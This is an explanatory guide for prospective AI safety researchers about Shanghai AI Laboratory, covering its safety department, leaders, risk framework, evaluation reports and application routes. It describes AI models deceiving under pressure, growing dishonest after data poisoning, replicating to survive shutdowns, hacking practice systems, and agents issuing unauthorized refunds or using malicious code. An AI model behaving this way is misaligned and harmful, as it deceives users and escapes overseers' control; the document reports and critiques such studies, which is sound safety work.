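# Shanghai AI Laboratory as an employer for AI safety researchers in China

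## What Shanghai AI Laboratory is and who does safety work there

Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室, also SHLAB or PJLab) is a research institute that the city of Shanghai opened in 2020. It trains large AI models, builds AI tools for scientists, and has a department that studies the dangers of such models. Some of the department's work is frontier safety research, which covers severe risks from the most capable models: help with cyberattacks or weapons, deception, and loss of human control. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the views of three senior Chinese researchers, describes the laboratory as one of the most active safety research organizations in China and says it does much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

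### A "new R&D institute"

Acting mayor Gong Zheng unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory on July 11, 2020, as the city's World AI Conference closed (He Wei, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). Companies signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan at the same ceremony, so the launch was part of an industrial policy event. Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer vision company SenseTime, directed the laboratory until his death in late 2023. Zhou Bowen had succeeded him by mid-2024. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, Elmgren and Guest (2024) note that the US government has sanctioned SenseTime over surveillance in Xinjiang. They also found some overlap between the company's staff and the laboratory's, but did not try to measure it.

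MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, classes the laboratory in its *Profile* as one of the country's "new R&D institutes" (新型研发机构). These are independent legal entities that do publicly backed research outside the universities and the older state academies, with more freedom over hiring and management. Some still have very close ties to the state. Shanghai's brain science center (上海脑科学与类脑研究中心), for example, describes itself in its 2025 budget, *上海市2025年市级单位预算*, as both a new R&D institute with its own legal personality and a public institution fully funded by the city's science commission. It is unknown whether Shanghai AI Laboratory has the same legal form. The laboratory uses a second name, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, in at least one standards project, so it may appear under that name in official documents.

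Unlike a university, the laboratory relies on partner institutions to award its students' doctorates. Its staff help write technical standards, but it cannot regulate as a ministry can. While a company has to make money, the laboratory has a public mission to support China's AI industry and, in its own words, to be a "globally renowned source of original AI theories and technologies."

According to Elmgren and Guest, the Shanghai municipal government funds Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the national government may too. They are unsure about national funding because the laboratory's status is unclear. Some unofficial sources call it a "national lab," an elite category that would probably bring central funding. The laboratory's employer profile on the job board China University Jobs describes it more vaguely as a "national-level new-type research institute."

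The laboratory's funding, headcount and computing power are unknown. *上海市2026年市级部门预算*, the 2026 budget of Shanghai's science commission (上海市科学技术委员会), covers 27 units and about 7.6 billion yuan, but the laboratory is not one of them.

The laboratory also helps shape how the city spends its research money. In April 2025 it and the science commission jointly issued a call for basic research on large models, 上海市科学技术委员会's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). The topics included robots that explore and learn new skills on their own, and models that keep evolving by themselves and in groups. The call offered up to two grants for each of these topics, with 500,000 yuan per project in the first phase. Both are capability research that a safety researcher would want to watch closely.

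### What else it builds

The laboratory is known mostly for work outside safety. Its flagship line is Intern (书生, "scholar"), a family of language and multimodal models and the scientific tools around them. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Zhou presented a new version of the Intern platform for scientific discovery. *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (范 and 江, 2026), an interview for the Shanghai news site The Paper, describes it as the main product so far of the laboratory's "Everest" plan to apply general AI to science. The platform is meant to take a researcher from a hypothesis to a physical experiment.

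OpenCompass ranks Chinese and foreign models on existing tests, most of which measure knowledge and reasoning. As of October 2024, Elmgren and Guest counted six safety tests on the platform, including tests for toxic language, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to adversarial attacks. They concluded that safety was not the laboratory's "stated focus," even though several of its projects closely matched what government safety institutes do.

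Zhou told 范 and 江 that each research field has an academic committee, which young researchers choose and lead, and that these committees set directions, divide resources and judge results, though this is the director's description of his own institute. It is unknown how the safety department fares when it competes for computing power with the teams that train models, and a candidate could ask about this in an interview.

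### The safety department and its people

The department is the Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. Outsiders are more likely to see its work under the name AI45, which appears on the laboratory's safety models, tools and papers. AI45Lab describes itself as an AI safety research group from the laboratory.

An older name also survives online and can confuse applicants. Shanghai AI Lab's AI Safety Center, or AISC, has a page that calls it a "research and nonprofit organization" with four aims:

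- safety throughout an AI system's life, from choosing a use case to delivering a product;
- alignment with human values, as opposed to alignment of behavior alone;
- monitoring how AI agents interact with society;
- linking government, universities and industry on AI policy.

The subjects overlap heavily with the present Center's. It is unknown whether the Center replaced the AISC, absorbed it or is the same group under a new name, so the AISC page is poor evidence of how the department works today.

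Four researchers stand out as leads, and the evidence that they are still in post varies a lot.

Yan Teng's position is the most recently confirmed. In January 2026 her page listed her as a research scientist at the Center. She has a doctorate from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and works on AI safety, alignment, value-driven design and governance, so she is the natural contact for someone whose background is not purely technical.

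Jing Shao, who also goes by Amanda Shao, studies multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) and AI agents, with an interest in their robustness, safety and explainability. As of October 2025, Shao's page listed her as a research scientist at the laboratory, an adjunct doctoral supervisor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a co-leader of a laboratory at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The newest paper on the page was from 2024, so it may already have been out of date. Shao did her doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where she worked with Tang Xiao'ou's multimedia group.

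Chaochao Lu was first author of a January 2024 survey of multimodal models that covered how well they generalize and reason about cause and effect, and how far people can trust them. Its "extreme risks" category included questions such as whether a model would help someone synthesize harmful compounds. Lu's current position is unknown, as is that of Dongrui Liu, the fourth lead. Applicants hoping to work with either may want to ask about their current position before building an application around them.

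Qiao Yu, whom Elmgren and Guest describe as a leading scientist and assistant director of the laboratory, ranks above the research leads. In July 2024 Qiao set out the laboratory's next steps on safety evaluation, including tests for systems of several AI agents and Chinese-language safety datasets for multimodal models. The same month, the laboratory and the city government announced a joint Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. Elmgren and Guest speculated that the new laboratory might be a bid to become China's official AI safety institute.

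### The AI-45° Law and Zhou Bowen's views

Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and later led AI at the online retailer JD.com. He says he has been thinking since 2016 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His public interest in safety is more recent and centers on the AI-45° Law, the source of the "45" in AI45.

Zhou holds that AI safety and capability should grow at the same rate in the long run, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. In his closing speech at a safety forum of the 2024 World AI Conference, he argued that capabilities had grown faster than safety and called for more investment in safety. He also compared AGI to nuclear fusion, according to MERICS, and called safety a global public good.

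Neither axis has an agreed unit, so nobody can check whether a given model sits on the line. The idea works better as a principle for dividing money and effort than as a law. Elmgren and Guest noticed that Zhou's graph resembles one from METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, but Zhou's standard is less demanding. METR recommends keeping safeguards sufficiently *ahead* of capabilities, while Zhou only calls for keeping them level.

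Zhou pairs the law with a roadmap, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI," which draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning (seeing a pattern, intervening, and imagining what would have happened otherwise). The lowest layer, "approximate alignment," includes basic methods such as fine-tuning a model on examples of good behavior. The middle layer, "intervenable," covers ways to intervene in a system and correct it, including mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a model's internal parts do. In the top layer, "reflectable," the model examines its own actions and refines its understanding of human values.

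The sorting into layers is questionable. In a 2024 speech, Zhou put reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, in the lowest layer. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* interprets the later paper on the ladder as placing it in the middle layer. The essay's more serious criticism is that several entries, including mechanistic interpretability, are research goals and not yet methods that anyone can rely on. The ladder is best read as a list of areas the director thinks worth funding, which is still useful to a job-seeker.

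The department's slogan follows from the same thinking. AI45Lab describes its core technical vision as a move from "Make AI Safe", which means building a capable model first and adding protections afterwards, to "Make Safe AI", which means making safety part of how the model is developed. The difference looks smaller in practice. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that the training of the lab's showpiece model, SafeWork-R1, does not obviously differ from the standard recipe for leading language models. Work that started from safety would usually involve new architectures or mathematical guarantees about behavior.

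In July 2026 Zhou told 范 and 江 that people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but that he now prefers to compare them to climbing a mountain, where every step up needs safe footing. He described two kinds of risk. AI is risky as a tool, since the same skill can attack a network or repair it. It is also risky as a thinking subject in its own right, which he compared to a tiger cub that looks adorable but may turn on people once it has grown. Frontier safety research addresses this second risk, and it is notable that the head of an institute that trains large models raised it.

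In his mountain analogy, Zhou said that climbers must not ignore danger to reach the summit, but that they must not stand still for the sake of safety either. A researcher who thinks that developers may at some point have to stop will probably disagree with the director.

It is hard to know how much weight to give statements like these, because prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting Communist Party policy in public, and some may talk about AI risk partly to look farsighted. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers both points and still gives Zhou a good deal of credit, because he supports one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in the country. That seems right, since the group's staff and papers are better evidence than his public statements.

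### *Anquan* and the laboratory's policy roles

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security." In AI policy it can also cover control of political content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that these focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive output. So an "AI *anquan*" project might be about bioweapons, data leaks or censorship, and you can't tell which from the title alone.

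The work of TC260, the main standards committee in this area, shows the competing meanings of "safety". Its technical standard for testing generative AI covered bias, privacy violations and political control of content. An early draft also mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. TC260 later began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, and Elmgren and Guest found that the first draft of that national standard left those risks out.

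Zhou chairs WG9, a working group dedicated to AI safety that TC260 announced on March 20, 2026. Concordia AI (2026), an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* that at the group's first meeting, on March 31, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognizing each other's test results. His four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a think tank under the industry ministry, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state center that evaluates information security.

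The six priorities TC260 published on April 4 are closer to that group's everyday concerns than to Zhou's speech. They include agent safety and guardrails, data protection, the grading of AI applications, and chatbots that imitate people. None mentions weapons or loss of control. More detailed plans may change this, and *AI Safety in China #26* suggests watching for a revised version of TC260's overall plan for AI safety standards.

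The laboratory's standards work predates WG9. As of 2024 it led a safety evaluation group within an industry association managed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Members included Tsinghua University, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu. The laboratory also helped draft a guide to evaluating multimodal models with SenseTime's Shanghai subsidiary and the police research institute that now supplies a vice-chair of WG9. Safety staff who do this kind of work will deal with *anquan* in all its senses.

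Shanghai AI Laboratory is a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, unlike Britain's institute, which is a government body that tests models itself. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in June 2025, its main job was to represent China in international discussions. Its member organizations, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, do the testing, and Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear. The network is based mainly in Beijing, and its listed address and phone number are both at Tsinghua University.

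## What its safety researchers have produced

The laboratory's papers closest to frontier safety are a framework for managing severe risks, two long reports that apply it, a paper on a model trained to be both safe and capable, and a study of AI agents that become less safe as they modify themselves. The research is broad, and the papers report bad results openly. But they contain mistakes, and the two risk reports cover tests of only other developers' models.

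### The Framework

The laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, or SafeWork-F1, in July 2025. It gives developers of the most capable models a procedure for finding severe risks, setting limits, testing models against those limits and acting on the results. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks such as AI agents colluding in fraud.

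For each risk, a developer starts with what the Framework calls an E-T-C analysis:

- **Environment:** where is the model deployed, and what can it reach?
- **Threat source:** who or what would cause the harm, a person or the model itself?
- **Capability:** what would the model need to be able to do?

Together, the answers form a threat scenario. The developer can then work out how it might unfold with standard engineering methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it.

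A red line is a threshold that marks an intolerable outcome. A yellow line is an early-warning threshold, marking a concrete scenario that could lead to it. The two lines create three zones. A developer can deploy a green model routinely, with continuous monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is red, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

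For cyberattacks, the environment might be a company network with ordinary defenses. The threat source could be a criminal using the model as an assistant, or the model running the whole attack itself. The capability is skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the first report to apply the Framework, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the assistant scenario with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They tested the second scenario by having AI agents attack practice systems without human help. No model did well enough on either test to cross the yellow line, so they rated cyber offense green.

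The weak point is how the laboratory turns test scores into zones. It helped write the thresholds, chose most of the tests and decided what the scores meant. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests, but it also co-wrote the Framework.

### The July 2025 zones

Chen and colleagues tested 18 models that were available by July 10, 2025. Thirteen had downloadable weights and came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. The other five were proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of the 18 crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the report in February 2026. The update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five of the original seven areas.

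| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 | What version 1.5 added |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Green | Harder tests, ten newer models |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Nothing |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow | Ten newer models, persuading other models |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Experiments on how training causes dishonesty |
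| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Green | Tests of agents that modify themselves |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | A new scenario, run on the 2025 models |
| Collusion between agents | None assigned | Nothing |

A green rating is less reassuring than it sounds. One of the deception tests asks a model a neutral question to find out what it "believes," then pressures it to say something else. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, about 83% of the 2025 models gave in, yet most were still rated green for deception. Someone who thinks lying under pressure warrants at least an early warning would have set a stricter threshold for yellow.

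The zones are also out of date. Concordia AI now runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests new models as they come out. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the first round, for the third quarter of 2025, which covered 15 developers and four areas: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Over the previous year, the highest risk index had risen 31% for cyber offense and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe, so they dominated the list of riskiest models.

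In August 2026, Concordia AI reported in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform a month earlier, so part of the rise could come from changes in method, and the threshold it used may differ from the Framework's yellow line. Even so, the July 2025 zones are not a reliable description of current models.

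### What changed in version 1.5

Liu and colleagues call current risks "manageable" but assign no zones, so a reader can't tell whether they think any of the newer models crossed a yellow line. The omission is strange because the report's purpose is to apply a framework built on zones.

The experiments are more ambitious than before. For cyber offense, the researchers expanded their test of autonomous attacks to 32 practice environments, using models available by the end of January 2026. Seventeen environments contain a single machine with one known flaw. Seven contain several machines, and in some of these the agent has to work out which machines are vulnerable. Five require the agent to break into one machine and use it to reach the next. The last three put the target behind an up-to-date web firewall. Each agent got five attempts per task and passed if at least one succeeded.

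Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an overall score of 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Claude solved 59% of the single-machine tasks but scored only 0.133 on the chained ones, and no model finished the longest chain. This pattern suggests that puzzles with one guaranteed flaw overstate how dangerous a model would be on a messy real network. The pattern may not have held for long, given what Concordia AI found six months later.

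The write-up contradicts itself on the firewalls. According to the text, every model failed against them, but the results table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333, meaning each got past one of the three. The overall scores add up only if those successes are counted. The text may be left over from an earlier draft, since the same part of the report mentions seven models and the table has ten. Somebody should have caught the error, because whether AI can get past live defenses is one of the most important things such a test can show.

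In the self-replication test, an agent runs as a service on a group of computers while an automated process keeps shutting down copies of the service. The agent's instructions are to keep the service available. To pass, it has to notice the shutdowns and set up a separate copy that the process won't shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 20%, but launched far more copies than it needed.

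Liu and colleagues describe this as "escape" and "survival," which seems too strong. The agent has orders to keep a service running, and starting another copy is a normal way to do that. They define self-replication as a model copying its weights and software onto other machines without supervision, but here the agent uses ordinary administrative commands to start a ready-made package on the same cluster. The test shows which models can do this and which do so excessively, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would try to preserve itself unasked. All the results come from models that were already in the 2025 report, so the section has no findings on newer ones.

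In the persuasion test, each of the ten newer models tried to change another model's opinion and succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time. Chatbots are agreeable, so these rates may reflect the listening model's weakness as much as the persuading model's skill, and the researchers themselves attribute the results to a tendency to comply. The 2025 report had tested persuasion on people, across nine controversial topics, which is much better evidence about the risk to the public.

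The finding on dishonesty may be the most useful one for alignment researchers. The team fine-tuned four open models on ordinary instructions mixed with a small share of bad medical advice, then measured how often the models lied under pressure about unrelated facts. With 1% bad data, the dishonesty rate rose by about 30 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and about 24 for ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Cleaning the data helped, but not nearly enough. The experiment's stated conclusion is that cleaning alone is insufficient, yet the report's change log includes the line "Data cleaning is effective."

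Version 1.5 also includes more work on defenses. In one experiment, an attacking agent repeatedly looks for flaws in a web application and a defending agent patches them. By the fifth round, the defender was fixing 90% of the flaws without breaking the application. When the agents cooperated instead, up to 60% of the fixes made the service unavailable. In another experiment, the team trained two small Qwen models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behavior. The report gives a 62% reduction in opinion shift for the smaller model, but the individual results in its table average about 60%.

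Fourteen of the 21 people credited on version 1.5 had also worked on the 2025 report, so much of the team stayed together. Dongrui Liu was one of three co-leads, Jing Shao was a corresponding author, and Chaochao Lu and Zhou Bowen contributed. The laboratory is the only institution on the title page, which shows that Liu and Lu were still publishing with it in February 2026, although this doesn't prove where anyone works now. The acknowledgments describe the project as a collaboration across departments, so people outside the Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI may also get to do this work.

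### SafeWork-R1

The risk reports evaluate models that others built, while *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes the laboratory's attempt to build a safer one itself, following the AI-45° Law. The model reasons about text and images. Its training method, SafeLadder, trains an existing model in stages using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Verifiers check the answers against several principles, and the results guide the training.

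When someone uses the finished model, it can also search for information and reflect before it answers. A separate "value model" can steer what it writes by estimating how good possible answers are. Users can correct a mistake by editing the model's written reasoning, and the model then adapts.

*SafeWork-R1* reports improvements in both safety and general reasoning, and concludes that the two can grow together. That is believable for this one model, and it is a helpful counterexample to the idea that safety training must make a model less capable. But it is weak evidence that the two will always grow together in the long run, because any good training run tries to improve a model on two sets of tests at once.

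Verifiers reward answers that look safe, and benchmarks then check for the same thing, so a model could do well on both by learning what graders reward. The safety scores therefore don't show whether it would behave the same way in situations that didn't look like tests, which matters most for deception and loss of control. The researchers also analyzed the model's internal representations and write of an "intrinsic safety mindset," a phrase that goes well beyond what such an analysis can establish.

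The laboratory published its first risk report in the same month as *SafeWork-R1*. The report used tougher tests, which covered deception, sabotage of safety evaluations and self-replication, but neither it nor version 1.5 includes SafeWork-R1 among its models.

### Agents that become less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a problem that one-off tests miss. Some AI agents improve themselves as they work, by storing memories of what went well or by writing tools that they can use again. Such an agent might pass a safety test on Monday and fail it on Friday, without anybody attacking it. The researchers call this "misevolution," and believe that theirs is the first systematic study of it. (The first author is Shuai Shao. Jing Shao and Dongrui Liu are the last two names on the paper.)

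The researchers found the problem even in agents built on top models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and they introduced security vulnerabilities when they made and reused tools.

Liu and colleagues repeated the study on 11 newer models. Their memory test has 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gives the agent a history of past actions and the feedback they earned, followed by a new request. In customer service, almost no model behaved unsafely without the history, but 10 of the 11 did so in 90% to 100% of cases when given it. A typical failure was to offer refunds that nobody had authorized, because refunds had earned good ratings before. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields.

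Agents did just as badly in the tool tests. When they looked for outside code to use and the code contained something malicious, they used it between 82% and 95% of the time. A simple written warning cut this rate to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but barely helped some other models, such as ByteDance's Doubao, whose rate fell only from 88% to 83%.

The test had forty cases across four fields, or about ten per field, so a single case moves a field's result by about ten points. The researchers also designed the histories, so the test shows what an agent does with a misleading past, but not how often agents pick one up in normal use. A single AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which responses were unsafe. The effect is so large that it would probably also appear in a larger, better test, but the exact percentages are not reliable estimates of rates in real deployments.

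In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. Surprisingly, agents with the rewritten instructions fell for fewer attacks. For the weakest model, the attack success rate dropped from 53% to 33%. The researchers point out that the forum was full of posts about security, so the agents may simply have read a lot of good advice. All four models in the comparison also used instructions that one MiniMax agent had rewritten, so the experiment reveals little about how each model would have changed by itself. The test included only 30 attacks.

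The laboratory's misevolution work perhaps shows its researchers' skill better than anything else it has published on frontier risks. They identified a plausible way for agents to go wrong, tested it early, and returned to it five months later with newer models.

### How good is the record?

Outside readers have mostly been positive about the first risk report. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it thorough in his newsletter Import AI and thought its findings resembled those of Western laboratories. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls the Framework and the report a significant step forward for China, which had done little on risks such as strategic deception. It adds that the field there remains "far more nascent" than in the United States and Britain. The researchers used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software,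 so skills learned at the laboratory should transfer well to evaluation jobs elsewhere.

According to Zhou's publication list at Tsinghua University, international AI safety institutions have adopted Chen and colleagues' report, but the list doesn't name them, so the claim is hard to check. No one outside the laboratory is known to have made a detailed attempt to reproduce its results, and the laboratory is not known to have replied publicly to its critics.

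Quality control is uneven. The worst example is AI45Lab's *Safety Report*, a web page presented as the safety evaluation for the F1.5 update. It gives scores for bias, resistance to jailbreaks and the like, concludes that "the model" meets the safety thresholds without naming a model, and labels its benchmark data "illustrative." It looks like a template put online before it was filled in. Applicants would do better to disregard its numbers and read the full technical report.

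The bigger doubt is whether any of this constrains the laboratory's own conduct. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published frontier safety policies, and the laboratory is not among them, possibly because its Framework reads more like guidance for developers in general than a promise about its own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines these documents as corporate policies that explain how a company keeps its risks acceptable, typically including commitments to pause. Its 65 criteria would also be a good way to assess the laboratory's Framework.

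Neither risk report tests a model from Intern, the laboratory's own flagship family. There is also no public evidence that the Framework has stopped or delayed a release. The laboratory may test Intern privately, or its models may be too far behind the frontier to come near a red line. But a safety researcher who wants to influence releases, and not only publish papers, should ask who at the laboratory has the authority to hold a model back.

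## How to apply and how researchers advance

The most promising way into safety work at Shanghai AI Laboratory is to email a safety researcher and ask for a long internship. A good intern can move on to a joint PhD or a full-time job. The laboratory also runs large general hiring rounds, but they open at set times of year, and the notices don't always mention safety.

### Long internships

Dongrui Liu's notice, *上海 AI Lab × 上交 / 复旦 / 浙大 联合培养博士生招生*, is the most detailed public guide to how a safety lead chooses people. It advertises joint PhDs, internships and full-time posts. The notice is undated, but Liu probably wrote it between November 2025 and January 2026, because it lists an honor from the AAAI 2026 conference and nothing from ICLR 2026, which accepted papers in January. It circulated through a GitHub collection of openings, so applicants should check with Liu that the terms still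 hold.

Liu asks interns for:

- at least six continuous months of research;
- a real interest in AI safety or large models;
- basic AI and programming skills, including PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks;
- the consent of their supervisor at their home university, if they are master's or doctoral students, before they apply.

The consent may be the hardest part, since a supervisor who agrees loses a student's work for half a year.

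To apply, a candidate emails Liu a CV, a transcript and a short introduction covering research interests and experience. The subject line should give the type of position and the candidate's name. Liu promises to read every email, but the later steps and the number of applicants are unknown.

The formal requirements are low, with no need for publications or a degree from a particular university, but the actual standard is probably higher. According to Liu's notice, most long-term interns in the group publish or submit papers to top conferences as first or joint first author.

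The advertised topics include agent safety and "extreme risks," but many of the group's listed papers are about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Others cover fairness and privacy. Someone who wants to work on deception or loss of control should agree on a project before committing six months.

Other safety researchers also recruit. Teng advertises for full-time staff, interns and joint PhD students. Jing Shao has sought full-time researchers and interns to work on safety, as well as master's and doctoral students, though that invitation may be old. Xuhong Wang, an assistant researcher at the Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, describes its openings for interns, joint PhD students, algorithm engineers and researchers as long-term. Applicants therefore don't need to wait for a hiring round before writing to these researchers.

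### The joint PhD

A joint PhD student does research at the laboratory and receives the degree from a partner university. Liu's partner universities are Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and Zhejiang. OpenDataLab's *Join Our Team*, a recruitment page from one of the laboratory's data teams, lists these three plus Tsinghua, Peking, Tongji, the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. A listed university may not have a place with a safety supervisor, which applicants can check with the supervisor before applying.

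Liu picks joint PhD students mainly from long-term interns who have done well. The internship lasts six months, and a strong CV is a poor substitute for it. Applicants will probably also have to meet the partner university's requirements. The number of places each lead gets per year is unknown.

One student, who doesn't work on safety, finished a two-year master's at USTC in July 2024, started a joint PhD there that September and expects to finish in 2027, according to the student's CV page, *Education*. The page lists the location as both Hefei, where USTC is, and Shanghai. Anyone whose partner university is outside Shanghai may want to ask how much time they would spend in each city.

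### Campus hiring

The laboratory's last full campus recruitment round with public details was for 2026 graduates. Its notice advertised more than 100 positions in algorithms, engineering, product, operations, solutions and support. Regular posts were open to people graduating between September 2025 and October 2026. A separate "Star" plan (星启计划), for people who stood out in research, engineering or competitions, also accepted those who had graduated as early as January 2025. The laboratory used the date on the degree certificate as the graduation date for both Chinese and foreign universities.

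Online applications opened on August 20, 2025. The laboratory then held six written-test sessions, followed by three to four rounds of interviews, and made offers on a rolling basis.

The notice also lists the kinds of people the laboratory wants, starting with "firm believers" in AGI, which a safety researcher may find awkward to discuss in an interview. It describes conference papers as a natural result of solving fundamental problems rather than a goal, whereas Liu uses them as a selling point. A candidate may need to talk about the same work differently in a campus interview and in an email to a safety lead.

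The algorithm directions listed are large models, machine learning theory, multimodal models, reinforcement learning and AI for science. Safety is not among them, though the list ends in "etc.," so safety posts may have existed anyway. The omission is still striking because two Shanghai Municipal Government notices from earlier in 2025, *Shanghai AI lab launches 2025 spring campus recruitment* (2025) and *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025), did include "trustworthy AI." A campus applicant who wants safety work would do well to write to a safety lead as well as fill in the form.

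The spring round also offered 2026 graduates internships that could turn into full-time jobs. If the laboratory repeats this offer, it may suit students who want a job rather than a doctorate.

No campus recruitment notice for 2027 graduates is known. The most recent recruitment news, 机器之心's *相约ECCV* (August 28, 2026), announced that the laboratory would recruit for more than 100 research and engineering posts at ECCV, a computer vision conference in Malmö, Sweden, on September 8–12. If the 2027 campus round followed the previous year's calendar, much of it is already over, so 2027 graduates should contact the laboratory now.

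### Postdocs, experienced researchers and engineers

The 2025 notices asked postdoc applicants for a solid research record in their field and the potential to become a leading academic figure. One former postdoc, Chao Yang, finished a doctorate at Tsinghua in 2022, worked on the security of large models under Qiao Yu, and then became a research scientist leading a group on model safety and decision-making. The newest item on Yang's page is from December 2024, so the group may have changed since.

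Age could be an obstacle. Shanghai's city-wide rules for postdocs in late 2022, reposted in 网易's *年薪最高70万元!上海招收5157名博士后人员*, generally required applicants to be under 35 and within three years of their doctorate. Employers could raise the age limit to 40 in some cases. The laboratory's current limits are unknown.

The summer 2025 notice listed two levels for experienced researchers. A "young scientist/researcher" leads or joins major projects and needs a solid record and the potential to become a top expert. This is the more realistic level for most people, and it is Liu's own title in Liu's notice. A "leading scientist" has to identify the basic problems of a field, break them into research questions and show a record of leading interdisciplinary work.

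Engineers need practical experience in AI and open-source projects, and cybersecurity is an accepted background. The work could suit someone who wants to build test environments for cyberattacks, like those in the laboratory's risk reports. The interview steps for experienced hires are unknown.

Some senior people may be able to hold a university post as well. The laboratory's campus recruitment notice for 2022 graduates, *全球校园招聘正式启动* (2021), described agreements with seven universities on dual appointments and on recognizing each other's professional titles. In May 2024 the laboratory recruited jointly with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to the hiring page of the university's School of Artificial Intelligence (上海交通大学人工智能学院). A dual appointment is worth asking about because a university role may make it easier to supervise doctoral students.

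### A timetable for a master's student

Suppose a student at a Chinese university will finish a three-year master's in June 2028 and wants either a joint PhD or a job on the safety team. The dates below assume that Liu's conditions still apply and that campus hiring follows the same calendar as in 2025.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Get the home supervisor's consent, ideally in writing, and read recent papers by two or three safety leads |
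| Early January 2027 | Email the best match with a CV, transcript and short introduction; try the next lead if there is no reply in two weeks |
| March 2027 | Start the internship |
| June 2027 | Ask whether the lead expects to have a joint PhD place for September 2028, and at which university |
| Late August 2027 | Complete the six months; apply in the campus round for 2028 graduates, even if the PhD looks likely |
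| Autumn 2027 | Apply to the partner university; take the laboratory's written test and interviews; stay on as an intern if possible |
| June 2028 | Graduate |
| Summer or September 2028 | Start the job or the joint PhD |

Each partner university sets its own deadlines, so the student should look them up in the spring. A student who starts in March finishes the six months just as campus hiring opens, while one who waits for the summer holidays would be applying for jobs and doctorates with only a few weeks of work to show.

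A student who asks their home supervisor for permission only after winning a place may have to turn it down. Someone who offers a ten-week summer stay, which is normal for internships in many countries, falls well short of Liu's minimum. An applicant who uses only the general form may do well in the tests and still end up on a team that trains models, because no one in the safety department knew to look for them.

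### How people advance

Discussing promotion at the laboratory, Zhou Bowen told 范 and 江 in July 2026 that its young-led academic committees are breaking down the hierarchy of directors found in traditional research institutes. The committees are supposed to ignore honorary titles and consider only whether someone has solved a real problem.

The laboratory also has a frontier exploration center for uncertain ideas that go against the consensus. Young researchers only have to explain what is new and different about their idea, without writing a long proposal. Those the center selects get extra computing power and staff, and pursue the idea alongside their main work. A successful project can become one of the laboratory's main research programs or a commercial product. Zhou also counts proving that an idea doesn't work as a success, because other researchers then don't have to try it.

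This could be valuable for safety research, where a good idea may not improve a model's test scores. It is unknown whether the center has supported any safety projects.

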